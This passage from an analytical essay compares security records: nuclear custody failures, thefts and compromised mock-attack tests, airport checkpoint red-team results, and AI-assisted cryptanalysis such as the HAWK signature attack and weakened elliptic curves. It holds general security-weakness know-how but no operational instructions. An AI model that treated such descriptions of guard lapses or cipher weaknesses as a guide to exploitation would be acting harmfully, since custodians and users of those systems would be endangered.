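Nobody was trying to steal the warheads, and a thief would have had to know about the mistake before the Air Force did, so the flight shows little about how well guards would stop an attack. It does show that custodians in a rich, stable country with sixty years of experience can fail at the basic task of knowing where six weapons are. Kristensen notes that 36 hours would have given thieves enough time to take the warheads out of the country.

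Afterwards, Kristensen asked the Air Force's combat command for its list of nuclear weapons incidents. The list contained 237 minor incidents since 2001 but no "Bent Spear", the military's term for a serious incident short of an accident, so the Minot flight was not on it. One officer told him privately that nobody had known what to call the flight. A second Air Force database listed only 78 minor incidents. Counting official near misses to measure the quality of custody would have left out the most important one.

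### The intruders at Y-12

In July 2012 three peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and used spray paint and blood to deface the building where the United States stores its bomb-grade uranium. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) reports that one of them was an 82-year-old nun. Guards took hours to respond, according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes "multiple system failures on several levels". All the layers of security were present, but several barely worked. Staff responded ineptly to alarms, security equipment had gone unrepaired, and managers relied too much on substitute measures.

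The breach showed that three people with no military equipment could get past the outer layers of security at one of the most important nuclear sites in America. It did not show that thieves could have left with uranium, because the activists did not enter the building or try to take anything. Activists also got through the perimeter of Volkel, a Dutch air base that stores NATO nuclear weapons, in a breach that became public in 2014. These protests are useful as accidental tests of security because protesters publicize their successes, which thieves would not do.

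### Stolen uranium and plutonium

Many of the states that guard nuclear weapons also hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are not in weapons but could be used to make them. The record for this material is much worse than for the weapons themselves, and Bunn counts about 20 well-documented cases of theft and smuggling.

Bunn starts with 18 incidents from 1993 to 2007 that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that monitors nuclear material. Three were accidental losses, such as a package that somebody threw away in New Jersey. The other 15 involved theft or smuggling, five of them with less than a gram of material. He adds three thefts from Russia in 1992 and 1993 that are missing from the agency's list, and seizures in Georgia in 2010 and Moldova in 2011. The US government considers a significant number of other cases confirmed but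 keeps them secret.

The largest quantities on the list are about 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in St. Petersburg and 2.7 kilograms in Prague, both in 1994. The 15 cases together involved about 7.8 kilograms of uranium and 0.4 kilograms of plutonium. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says that hundreds of tons of these materials exist, in 22 countries. The known thefts are therefore at most about 40 parts per million of the total, similar to the prevalence of fake banknotes. Central banks can tolerate that rate of counterfeiting, but the same rate of theft is more dangerous for nuclear material because a bomb requires only kilograms of it.

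The true amount could be larger. Police or customs officers discovered most cases by catching someone with the material, so thieves who never tried to sell it may have escaped notice. In 1999 a driver carrying a vial of highly enriched uranium failed to find a buyer in Turkey and set off for Romania. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says that a Bulgarian customs officer became suspicious and had his car searched. Smugglers often describe a small quantity as a sample of a larger stock. The Moldovan group had 4.4 grams but offered nine kilograms for $31 million. Smugglers have reason to exaggerate, but Moldovan officials reported that members of the group still at large had a kilogram.

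The count is difficult to update because the IAEA stopped publishing its list of individual cases after 2008. An IAEA (2019) fact sheet reports 12 trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium from 1993 to 2018. These totals are not directly comparable with Bunn's figures, which include cases that governments never confirmed, but they don't suggest a large increase.

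More recent figures cover a much wider range of material. Governments reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, and the IAEA links 359 of them to trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts, but most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the increase to countries reporting older incidents.

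Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved grams. The agency says the last seizure involving kilograms was in 1994, although Bunn's list includes 1.7 kilograms in Moscow in 1995. Either way, the largest known thefts date from the years just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when many of its nuclear sites had lost money and staff.

### Why material is harder to guard

A warhead has to be stolen whole, and its place in the store is then visibly empty. Uranium and plutonium often come as powder, liquid or scrap, which someone can take a little at a time. The owner has to measure the stock, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year and can measure the total to within 1%, an employee could take five kilograms over the year and the loss would be smaller than the 10-kilogram error.

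Such uncertainties are large in the American accounts. In 1996 the Department of Energy reported that it could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium, and it later reported a gap of 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium. Together these would be enough for hundreds of bombs. Bunn thinks it very likely that some of the material went into waste, that some never existed because the plants overestimated their production, and that nobody stole any of it. But the accounts are too poor to prove this. In 2012 the department reduced the plutonium gap to 2.4 tons, partly because workers had found 0.3 tons while closing one plant.

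Poor accounting can also hide a large theft. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium seemed to be missing from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the balance of evidence suggests that the plant's senior managers stole it for Israel, but he doubts that anyone will ever know for sure. If he is right, this theft was many times larger than all the confirmed thefts combined.

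Nuclear material is also kept in more places than weapons are, and it has more uses. Employees at power companies, research reactors and fuel plants have to work with it every day. Until 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission had no rules on how private companies should protect it, because it assumed they would guard anything worth that much money. But a bomb made from stolen uranium could do a city far more harm than the company's loss of the purchase price. One plant in New York State held enough plutonium for many bombs and had one guard by day and none at night. Sometime between 2005 and 2010, an American team visited a foreign site with a large stock of highly enriched uranium and found no perimeter fence, intrusion sensors or cameras.

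Guards have also sometimes failed against force. In 2007 two armed teams attacked Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. One team got through a 10,000-volt fence, disabled the intrusion detectors, shot a worker in the emergency control center and left without meeting the security force.

Insiders had a role in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026), a nonprofit that rates countries' nuclear security. Yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear material or facilities require staff to report suspicious behavior. In 2014 somebody sabotaged a Belgian nuclear power plant, causing about €30 million in damage. Investigators concluded after seven years that an insider was responsible, but could not gather enough evidence to charge anyone.

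The comparison between nuclear weapons and nuclear material is the best evidence that the form of custody matters. Many of the same governments guard both, sometimes on the same sites, and have had only material stolen. Those thefts also show that some people are willing to steal from nuclear facilities. But part of the difference is probably that fewer people try to steal weapons. Someone who steals a few grams of uranium for money may have no interest in a warhead, which is harder to hide and sell.

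Reducing the number of places that hold material avoids many of these problems. Over two decades, 25 countries have removed all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, according to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material*, so dozens of sites no longer need such protection. But Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, says only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016. She also describes fears of theft after reports that Iran had moved about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the 2025 attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United States, meanwhile, plans to give plutonium from old warheads to start-ups that want to turn it into reactor fuel (Stimson Center, *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026*, 2026), so more organizations would have material to guard.

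### Decay through complacency

Custody is expensive. By 2012 the Department of Energy was spending about $1.8 billion a year on security, mostly for weapons and weapons-usable material. That is one and a half times the cost of America's air marshals, and it excludes the armed forces' own spending.

Bunn argues that the main threat to this effort is complacency, the belief that theft is unlikely and existing security is good enough. In his account, American security improves suddenly after a shock and then slowly declines. After a 1985 review found weaknesses across the Department of Energy's sites, the department spent about $1.5 billion on improvements. Within a few years budgets fell again, and security managers warned that they could not protect the weapons and material adequately.

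Companies and government sites resisted each new requirement. Their satisfaction with existing security seemed to have nothing to do with how good it was. When the Atomic Energy Commission first asked for at least two armed guards on shipments of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the industry called the guards unnecessary and probably ineffective.

A defense with no visible failures is especially prone to this. A central bank can see counterfeiting rise and issue a new note, but custodians of nuclear weapons have no similar measure. A site where the guards are alert and one where they ignore alarms look the same from outside until something goes wrong. Warnings of declining attention went back at least a decade before the Minot flight. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the causes and made 16 recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections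 Lacking* reports that the study's leader, retired general Larry Welch, told the Senate that inspections had become too narrow to show whether units were ready.

Governments can also prompt improvements in security without waiting for a theft. Bunn credits congressional investigations, outside reviews and realistic tests, including mock attacks, with several of the American improvements. But governments have to keep funding this scrutiny when nothing seems to be wrong, and Roecker thinks that nuclear security now gets less attention than at any time in decades.

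### Whether the danger is overstated

Some people think the risk of nuclear theft gets too much attention, and the IAEA's figures give them some support. Most trafficking is opportunistic, with little planning, money or technical skill, although a few cases in the past decade looked more organized. The agency does not know how many sales have succeeded and finds it hard to say what an illicit nuclear market would consist of. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear bomb, despite decades of fear that one would.

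Terrorists who stole material would still have to move it, build a working weapon and deliver it without being caught. The political scientist John Mueller, who co-wrote the aviation studies, has long argued that this makes nuclear terrorism extremely unlikely. If a plot had 20 steps and an even chance of failing at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a group with skilled members and a protected place to work would be more likely to pass many of them. Bunn notes that an American experiment in the 1960s found that two or three physicists with no background in weapons could produce a credible bomb design.

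The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides are reasoning from an absence of disasters. Skeptics think there are few capable thieves, while Bunn points to weak sites that such thieves could one day find and thinks even a small chance of a destroyed city justifies spending more.

Bunn supports a proposal that could provide better evidence. A small intelligence team would pose as buyers and try to obtain material for a bomb. If it succeeded, governments would learn which sites and smugglers to worry about. If it failed repeatedly, terrorists would probably fail too. Unlike the record for weapons, this test would produce a known number of attempts. Bunn warns that the team would need to be careful, because a convincing buyer might encourage someone to steal.

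## Tests by hired attackers and detection experiments

People who stage an attack know how many competent people tried, which airlines and nuclear custodians can't learn from their records. Researchers use the same approach when they place test orders with companies that make DNA. But the success rate covers only the part of the defense that the testers faced, so a test in which someone carries a fake bomb through a checkpoint doesn't show that he could build a real one.

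### Airport checkpoints

Undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, as Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). In one case a tester set off an alarm, but screeners missed the fake bomb on his body when they patted him down. The figures came from officials briefed on a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA. Other officials confirmed them to CNN, according to CBS58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The official results remain classified.

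The inspector general, John Roth, described the tests in general terms to the Senate (Roth 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). His auditors tested eight airports of different sizes, not the "dozens" reported in the news, and got consistent results. Equipment, procedures and staff all failed at times, and some layers of security were "simply missing".

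Three detections in 70 attempts is a rate of about 4%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 1% to 12%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because tests at the same airport share equipment and managers. The result is still far below the 30% that Stewart and Mueller assumed for checkpoints in their bombing model, and further below the 50% to 85% that other experts had estimated.

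Screeners did better in the next round, but still badly. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source familiar with the classified results, who told ABC News that screeners failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". An 80% failure rate would mean they caught nearly five times as large a share as in 2015. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) publicly confirmed only that its testers again found weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures. Without the number of attempts or a description of the items, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was real.

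The inspector general's auditors tested checkpoints again in 2025 and found serious vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. They questioned whether the equipment could support that year's looser screening rules. No failure rate has become public. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the agency responsible for fixing the problem could not formally discuss it with the auditors. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told lawmakers that the TSA had carried out all the recommendations. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

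Slow repairs are an old problem. *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that a 2019 audit found the TSA had not formally resolved nine weaknesses exposed by undercover tests. Roth told the Senate that checked-baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014, despite over $550 million of spending. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that ignoring the results of such a test can be far worse than never running it. A defender who tests but fixes nothing has created a list of his own weaknesses that someone could leak.

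### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

Guards at American nuclear power plants do much better in tests than airport screeners, but the tests are very different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks at each plant every three years, and at two private plants that process weapons-usable material. Inspectors study the site and design attacks on its weak points with advice from military special forces. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, or to steal the material. Both sides use electronic equipment to simulate weapons.

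The guards defended effectively in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Two of the other exercises were ineffective and one was marginal, meaning the attackers destroyed some of their targets but not enough to succeed. If only the two ineffective exercises count as successful attacks, the attackers' success rate was 6%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 20%. There have been between zero and two ineffective exercises a year since 2018.

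The defenders in these tests know that an attack is coming, because the site keeps its normal guards on duty and assembles a second force to fight the mock attackers. The attackers also have to stay within the "design-basis threat", an official description of the numbers, equipment and tactics that a site must be able to defeat. The 6% figure is therefore the success rate of a limited attack on alert guards. It doesn't include the chance that guards on an ordinary night ignore the alarm, as they did when activists broke into Y-12 in 2012.

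Y-12 also provides the best-documented case of a compromised test. In June 2003 its guards won all four mock attacks they faced, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The result made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the defenders had watched the simulations the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors judged the results "tainted" and unreliable.

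The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced weaker guards with better ones, and kept extra armed staff on standby. They also said some guards had disabled the equipment that registers a simulated gunshot. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and two employees named by witnesses denied taking part. The company that supplied the guards also helped plan the tests, and part of its pay depended on its performance.

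The 2003 leak came to light because simulations had predicted that the guards would lose at least once. If the simulations had favored the guards, their four wins would have looked like the result of good security.

Y-12 had another leak after the 2012 break-in, when the Department of Energy sent inspectors to examine the guards. Many guards received a written knowledge test in advance, along with the answers, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*. Carelessness seems to have played a large part this time. Officials had emailed the test to contractors for comment, and a manager at the guard company forwarded it, Oak Ridge Today reported in *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012). Airport tests have also leaked. In one round, which tested access to secure areas, TSA officials circulated the testers' methods and even a description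 of one tester, according to Defense Daily.

The NRC now plans to give plant operators a larger role in these tests. After 2028, it intends to watch a single exercise that the operator runs instead of staging its own. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the commission's staff also proposed letting operators write the attack scenarios (subject to approval), capping their difficulty, and dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". They argue that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort the outcome, and that the labels encourage operators to try to win the exercise rather than look for weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but the staff acknowledge that operators would be helping to design their own tests, which was part of the problem at Y-12. Dropping the labels would also end the annual count of failures, one of the few public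 measures of how well guards perform against a competent attack.

### Rushing an open cockpit

Aviation experts have also staged attacks on the cockpit during the seconds when its door is open. Stewart and Mueller describe a 2011 study of the problem by RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards. Its trials used highly trained attackers and defenders. Crew members who blocked the way without equipment "did not produce satisfactory results", and RTCA concluded that a team of attackers might take over the cockpit within seconds.

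RTCA left passengers out of its assessment because they would have too little time to understand what was happening and act. Stewart and Mueller doubt that air marshals would react fast enough either. An attack timed for when the cockpit door opens could therefore defeat several layers at once. In Stewart and Mueller's hijacking model, 66 of every 1,000 attempts succeed. If the door, the passengers and the crew all fail, about 311 succeed. Nearly all the remaining protection comes from measures before boarding, including the checkpoint.

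The trials are good evidence that the gap exists and support the case for secondary barriers, but they are weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. RTCA assumed a team of armed, athletic and highly trained attackers, and Stewart and Mueller say that such people seem scarce among terrorists. A trial also cannot safely reproduce the violence of a real hijacking, in which defenders may freeze or fight much harder than in an exercise.

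### Detection experiments with banknotes

A detection experiment can estimate how often cashiers miss a fake, which counts of fake banknotes do not show. If some people sort the notes by sight, some by touch and some by both, comparing their results shows which security features people use. The experimenter has to count the genuine notes people reject as well as the fakes they catch, because someone who rejects every note will catch every fake.

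People would probably do better in such an experiment than in a shop, because participants know that some of the notes are fake. Suppose a cashier in an experiment catches 90% of fakes and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine notes. If she were equally strict at work, where perhaps 14 notes in a million are fake, she would turn away about 800 genuine notes for every fake she caught. She would soon stop checking most notes. If she looked closely at only one in ten, she would catch only 9% of the fakes.

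A covert test, in which someone tries to spend fakes at an ordinary till, would give a detection rate closer to the one forgers face. The same reasoning may help explain the airport results. Real bombs are far rarer than fake banknotes, so a screener can work a whole career without seeing a bomb, and nearly every alarm she investigates will be false.

### Why weak checkpoints have not led to more hijackings

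Hijackings have become rare, which is surprising if checkpoints miss most of what testers carry. Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who coined the term "security theater", told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers' willingness to fight. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, disagreed. He thinks that passengers may not realize a hijacking is under way, and that even the primitive screening of the 1970s deterred attackers.

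Stewart and Mueller's models support Schneier in one respect, because the checkpoint contributes little to their totals. They assumed that checkpoints stop 30% of bombers. Using the 4% from the 2015 tests instead raises the number of aircraft lost per 1,000 bombing attempts from 69 to about 94. In the hijacking model, lowering the checkpoint rate from their assumed 10% to 4% raises the number of successes from 66 to about 70. In both models, the defense as a whole still stops more than 90% of attempts when the checkpoint hardly works.

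But doors and passengers cannot explain why there have been so few failed attacks. When passengers overpower a hijacker or a bomb fails to explode, the public usually hears about it. The shoe bomber and the underwear bomber both boarded abroad. If no bomber or trained team of hijackers has boarded at an American airport in the past 25 years, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of such boardings over that period is three. If checkpoints miss 80% of attackers, three expected boardings correspond to only about four attackers arriving at checkpoints. This estimate leaves out anyone who boarded and then lost his nerve, but it suggests that very few people have tried.

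The calculation assumes that the test results apply to real attackers. If checkpoints stopped 95% of them, the bound would rise from four to 60. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, gave a reason to think the tests exaggerate the weakness. He called the agency's testers "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. That explanation does not fit the 2015 tests, because Roth said his auditors had no special knowledge or training. He also told Congress the TSA's own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. If insiders and ordinary auditors succeed about equally often, inside knowledge is probably not the main reason they succeed.

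Testers have other advantages over real attackers. They don't risk prison or death, so they may look calmer, and they receive a mock bomb that never has to work. But if checkpoints had stopped dozens of real bombers, prosecutors would probably have put many of them on trial. The TSA finds thousands of prohibited items a year. Nobody knows how many of their owners planned an attack, but attacks with the items that screeners miss are rare, which suggests that very few did.

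Few people try to attack airliners, perhaps because police and intelligence agencies catch plotters before they reach an airport, because the defenses deter them, or because few people want to attack airliners in the first place. After a leak in 2015, news organizations reported that checkpoints had missed 96% of test items, and no wave of attacks followed. This is weak evidence that fear of the checkpoint was not all that held attackers back. The whole system may still deter them, since an attacker who expects to pass the checkpoint may expect the cockpit door or the passengers to stop him.

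To get better evidence, the TSA could give one group of testers its full procedures and another only public information, then have both carry the same mock weapons. This would measure how much inside knowledge matters. Researchers could also study deterrence by asking convicted terrorists which targets they had considered and why they rejected some of them. Reports of giving up on airliners because of the checkpoint would support Price, while reports of worrying about doors and passengers would support Schneier. If most had never considered an airliner, the low number of attacks would be weak evidence about any of the defenses.

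## Public attempts to break encryption

Anyone in the world can try to break modern encryption as often as they like, without going near a guard or a fence, whereas hired testers make a few dozen attempts on one part of a defense. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A digital signature is a number attached to a message that lets the recipient check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. A browser uses signatures to check that it has reached a bank's real website, and encryption to keep outsiders from reading what it and the bank then send each other.

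An attacker can record encrypted traffic and spend years trying to break it without anyone noticing, so alarms, police and deterrence do little to protect it. The most widely used encryption methods nevertheless appeared secure for decades. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were affected.

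### The gap between using a key and guessing it

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, uses one key that the sender and receiver share. The key lets a computer unscramble a message in a tiny fraction of a second. The simplest attack is to try every possible key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 possibilities, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. In a century, they would have about one chance in 100 billion of finding the key.

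Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work and barely slows the user. A programmer can therefore make encryption twice as hard to break just by lengthening the key, while a central bank would have to invent a new protection to make its notes twice as hard to forge. Cryptographers also measure the strength of a method in bits. A method has 100 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^100 steps.

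Signatures need a different kind of mathematics because everyone must be able to check them but only one person should be able to make them. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. In RSA, a method from the 1970s, the public key contains the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is quick, but a forger has to work backwards from the product to find them. The work this takes grows more slowly with key length than the work of guessing a key, so RSA keys have to be longer. An 862-bit RSA key has only about 74 bits of security, according to *New RSA number factored*. Elliptic-curve methods were supposed to give 128 bits of security with 256-bit keys.

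Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on an encryption method would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Their confidence that it is hard comes mainly from the number of people who have tried to solve it and failed.

### What failed attacks can show

NIST chooses new cryptographic methods through open competitions, in which designers publish every detail and other researchers try to break the candidates, often successfully. In the competition that produced NIST's first quantum-resistant standards, researchers broke several candidates, including SIKE, which took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Because the process catches bad designs, surviving it is evidence that a design is secure.

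Researchers can also measure how close they are to breaking an encryption method, while custodians of nuclear weapons have no comparable way to measure how close a thief has come. AES with a 128-bit key repeats the same scrambling step ten times, and researchers practice on versions with fewer repetitions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on a seven-step version by a factor of 200 to 800. Even the faster attack takes about 2^89 operations, and the victim must first encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

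A record without breaches is much weaker evidence of security when the design is secret, because it may only mean that nobody competent has tried to break it, as with Herley's password. If the design leaks, its owner may have to replace the whole system. With a published method, only the key is secret, and users can change it.

But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that many people will study it. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, is part of an international standard and repeats its scrambling step 24 times. The best published attack on a 13-step version needed 2^86 units of work, far too much to carry out. Mythos found an attack on that version that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still unbroken, but the earlier figure was evidently so high because people had put little effort into attacking LEA.

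In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that too few experts have worked on the mathematics behind public-key methods, even famous ones such as RSA, to be certain that no good attacks remain. He is more confident in ciphers such as AES, which designers deliberately make messy. Public-key methods need a neat structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and an attacker may find another shortcut.

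### Ways around the mathematics

Strong encryption protects only against people who lack the key. A thief who copies the key from a laptop can read everything encrypted with it. A customer who follows a link to a fake bank website may have a securely encrypted connection to a fraudster. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a sound method into software, and Anthropic says Mythos found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many programs use.

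Attackers who can use these routes have little reason to try 2^128 keys. Attacks on the cipher itself may almost never succeed while criminals still read many encrypted messages, just as a locked cockpit door doesn't stop a pilot who is already inside.

### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves if engineers can build them large enough. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its competition (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). NIST had some doubts about HAWK, and a statement quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, mentions its "relatively novel security assumptions".

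By June, Mythos and one Anthropic researcher had found an attack that roughly halved HAWK's bits of security. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this area, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. The designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

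HAWK came with a proof that forging signatures would require solving a certain puzzle. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof was correct but the puzzle was easier than the designers had estimated. Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the lattice, the many-dimensional grid of points that HAWK is based on. Earlier researchers had shown that finding such a symmetry would help an attacker, but hadn't established whether anyone could find one. Green notes that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics.

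The competition worked as intended, since the flaw came to light before anyone relied on HAWK. But the case also makes surviving expert review weaker evidence that a scheme is secure. In a week, one non-specialist working with an AI model found a flaw that experts had missed in two years of review. An attack can also fail because the attacker wrongly gives up on it. Two copies of the model examined the key idea, and the first dismissed it as infeasible before the second made it work. A human expert may well have given up at the same point.

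AI could make future tests much more demanding, so methods that survive them would deserve more trust than methods that only people have examined. But checking the results is a bottleneck. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it on a weakened version of HAWK and seeing it recover a key. The AES attack is too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

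### The factoring records of 2026

RSA has a public set of challenge numbers that anyone may try to factor. The record for the largest one factored had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one with Claude's help. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work 30 graphics chips would do in a year. Lu factored an 895-bit number in November.

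RSA keys in use today are normally at least 2,048 bits long. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the same method would take 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record, or about a trillion GPU-years. A 1,024-bit key, which some old systems still use, would take only about 30 times as much work as the record, or roughly 300 days on Weis's machines. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack 1,024-bit keys with even less work, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

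The September records came from adapting existing software to run on graphics chips. Such improvements are gradual, and defenders can anticipate them. The estimate for 2,048 bits assumes that nobody finds a better factoring method, and a similar assumption failed for HAWK.

### Weaknesses in methods already in use

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to replace older cryptography faster. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this three days later, adding that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The systems therefore had unreported weaknesses throughout the years in which public attacks on them failed.

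The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders have had to guess what is affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which browsers and messaging apps use heavily. His main evidence is that the NSA told operators to look for curves other than two larger ones, but did not tell them to look for RSA. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys, so the NSA might have given the same instructions without a new attack.

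Other evidence supports Valsorda. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. It also reports that on March 15, 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Elliptic curves are the most likely candidate, but no public paper confirms this.

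Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They mean that an attack takes less computation than it should, even if it is still impractical. If an attack reduced 128 bits of security to 110, the billion computers in the earlier example would still need about 41 million years, but at 64 bits they would need only 18 seconds. The government's statement that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" rules out little between these extremes. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical, and affordable only to a few organizations. Nobody has publicly used it to read a message or forge a signature.

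Someone may also have found the weakness earlier and kept it secret. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA did, partly because the agency left P-256 off its list of methods for top-secret information in 2015. This is speculation, and an agency that only wanted a larger safety margin would have done the same.

A mathematical flaw in an encryption method is a particularly broad common-cause failure because it weakens every system that uses the method at the same time, however carefully each owner has guarded his keys. It can also expose old messages, because an attacker who recorded them years ago can read them once he can break the method.

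### Moving to quantum-resistant methods

Governments were already planning to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers. NIST's schedule is to discourage the use of both methods after 2030 and forbid it after 2035 in the systems NIST governs. The main replacements are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect these replacements. Both companies now aim to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

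Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures, since attackers may already be storing messages to decrypt later. Signatures are harder to replace because a system stays open to forgery until it rejects every vulnerable key it used to trust. Central banks have the same problem with old series of banknotes.

The replacements rely on lattices, which researchers have studied for less time than factoring. In November Anthropic shared an algorithm, produced by AI, for attacking some lattice problems with a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged it far from practical in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Using it against ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves impractical. The panel expects the algorithm to improve but does not know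 whether it will ever endanger real keys. Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers. Valsorda finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the AI companies searched for weaknesses in the new standards and found nothing worse. A more capable model might still find a more serious weakness.

The panel recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. This is a layered defense whose layers are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The panel also wants NIST to standardize more varied designs, and engineers to build systems that can switch methods quickly. However, the most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519. If Valsorda is right about the smaller curves, Curve25519 is already weak, and the hybrid's users depend mostly on ML-KEM, the newer method.

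## Comparing the cases: which features go with near-perfect reliability

Nuclear custody, cockpit doors, banknotes and the best encryption share several features, but those features can explain their records only if less reliable defenses lack them. Spam filters, drug interdiction, container inspection and card payments are useful comparisons. All four face attackers who adapt, and governments or companies have spent heavily on them for years, yet attacks still succeed every day.

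### Four defenses that leak

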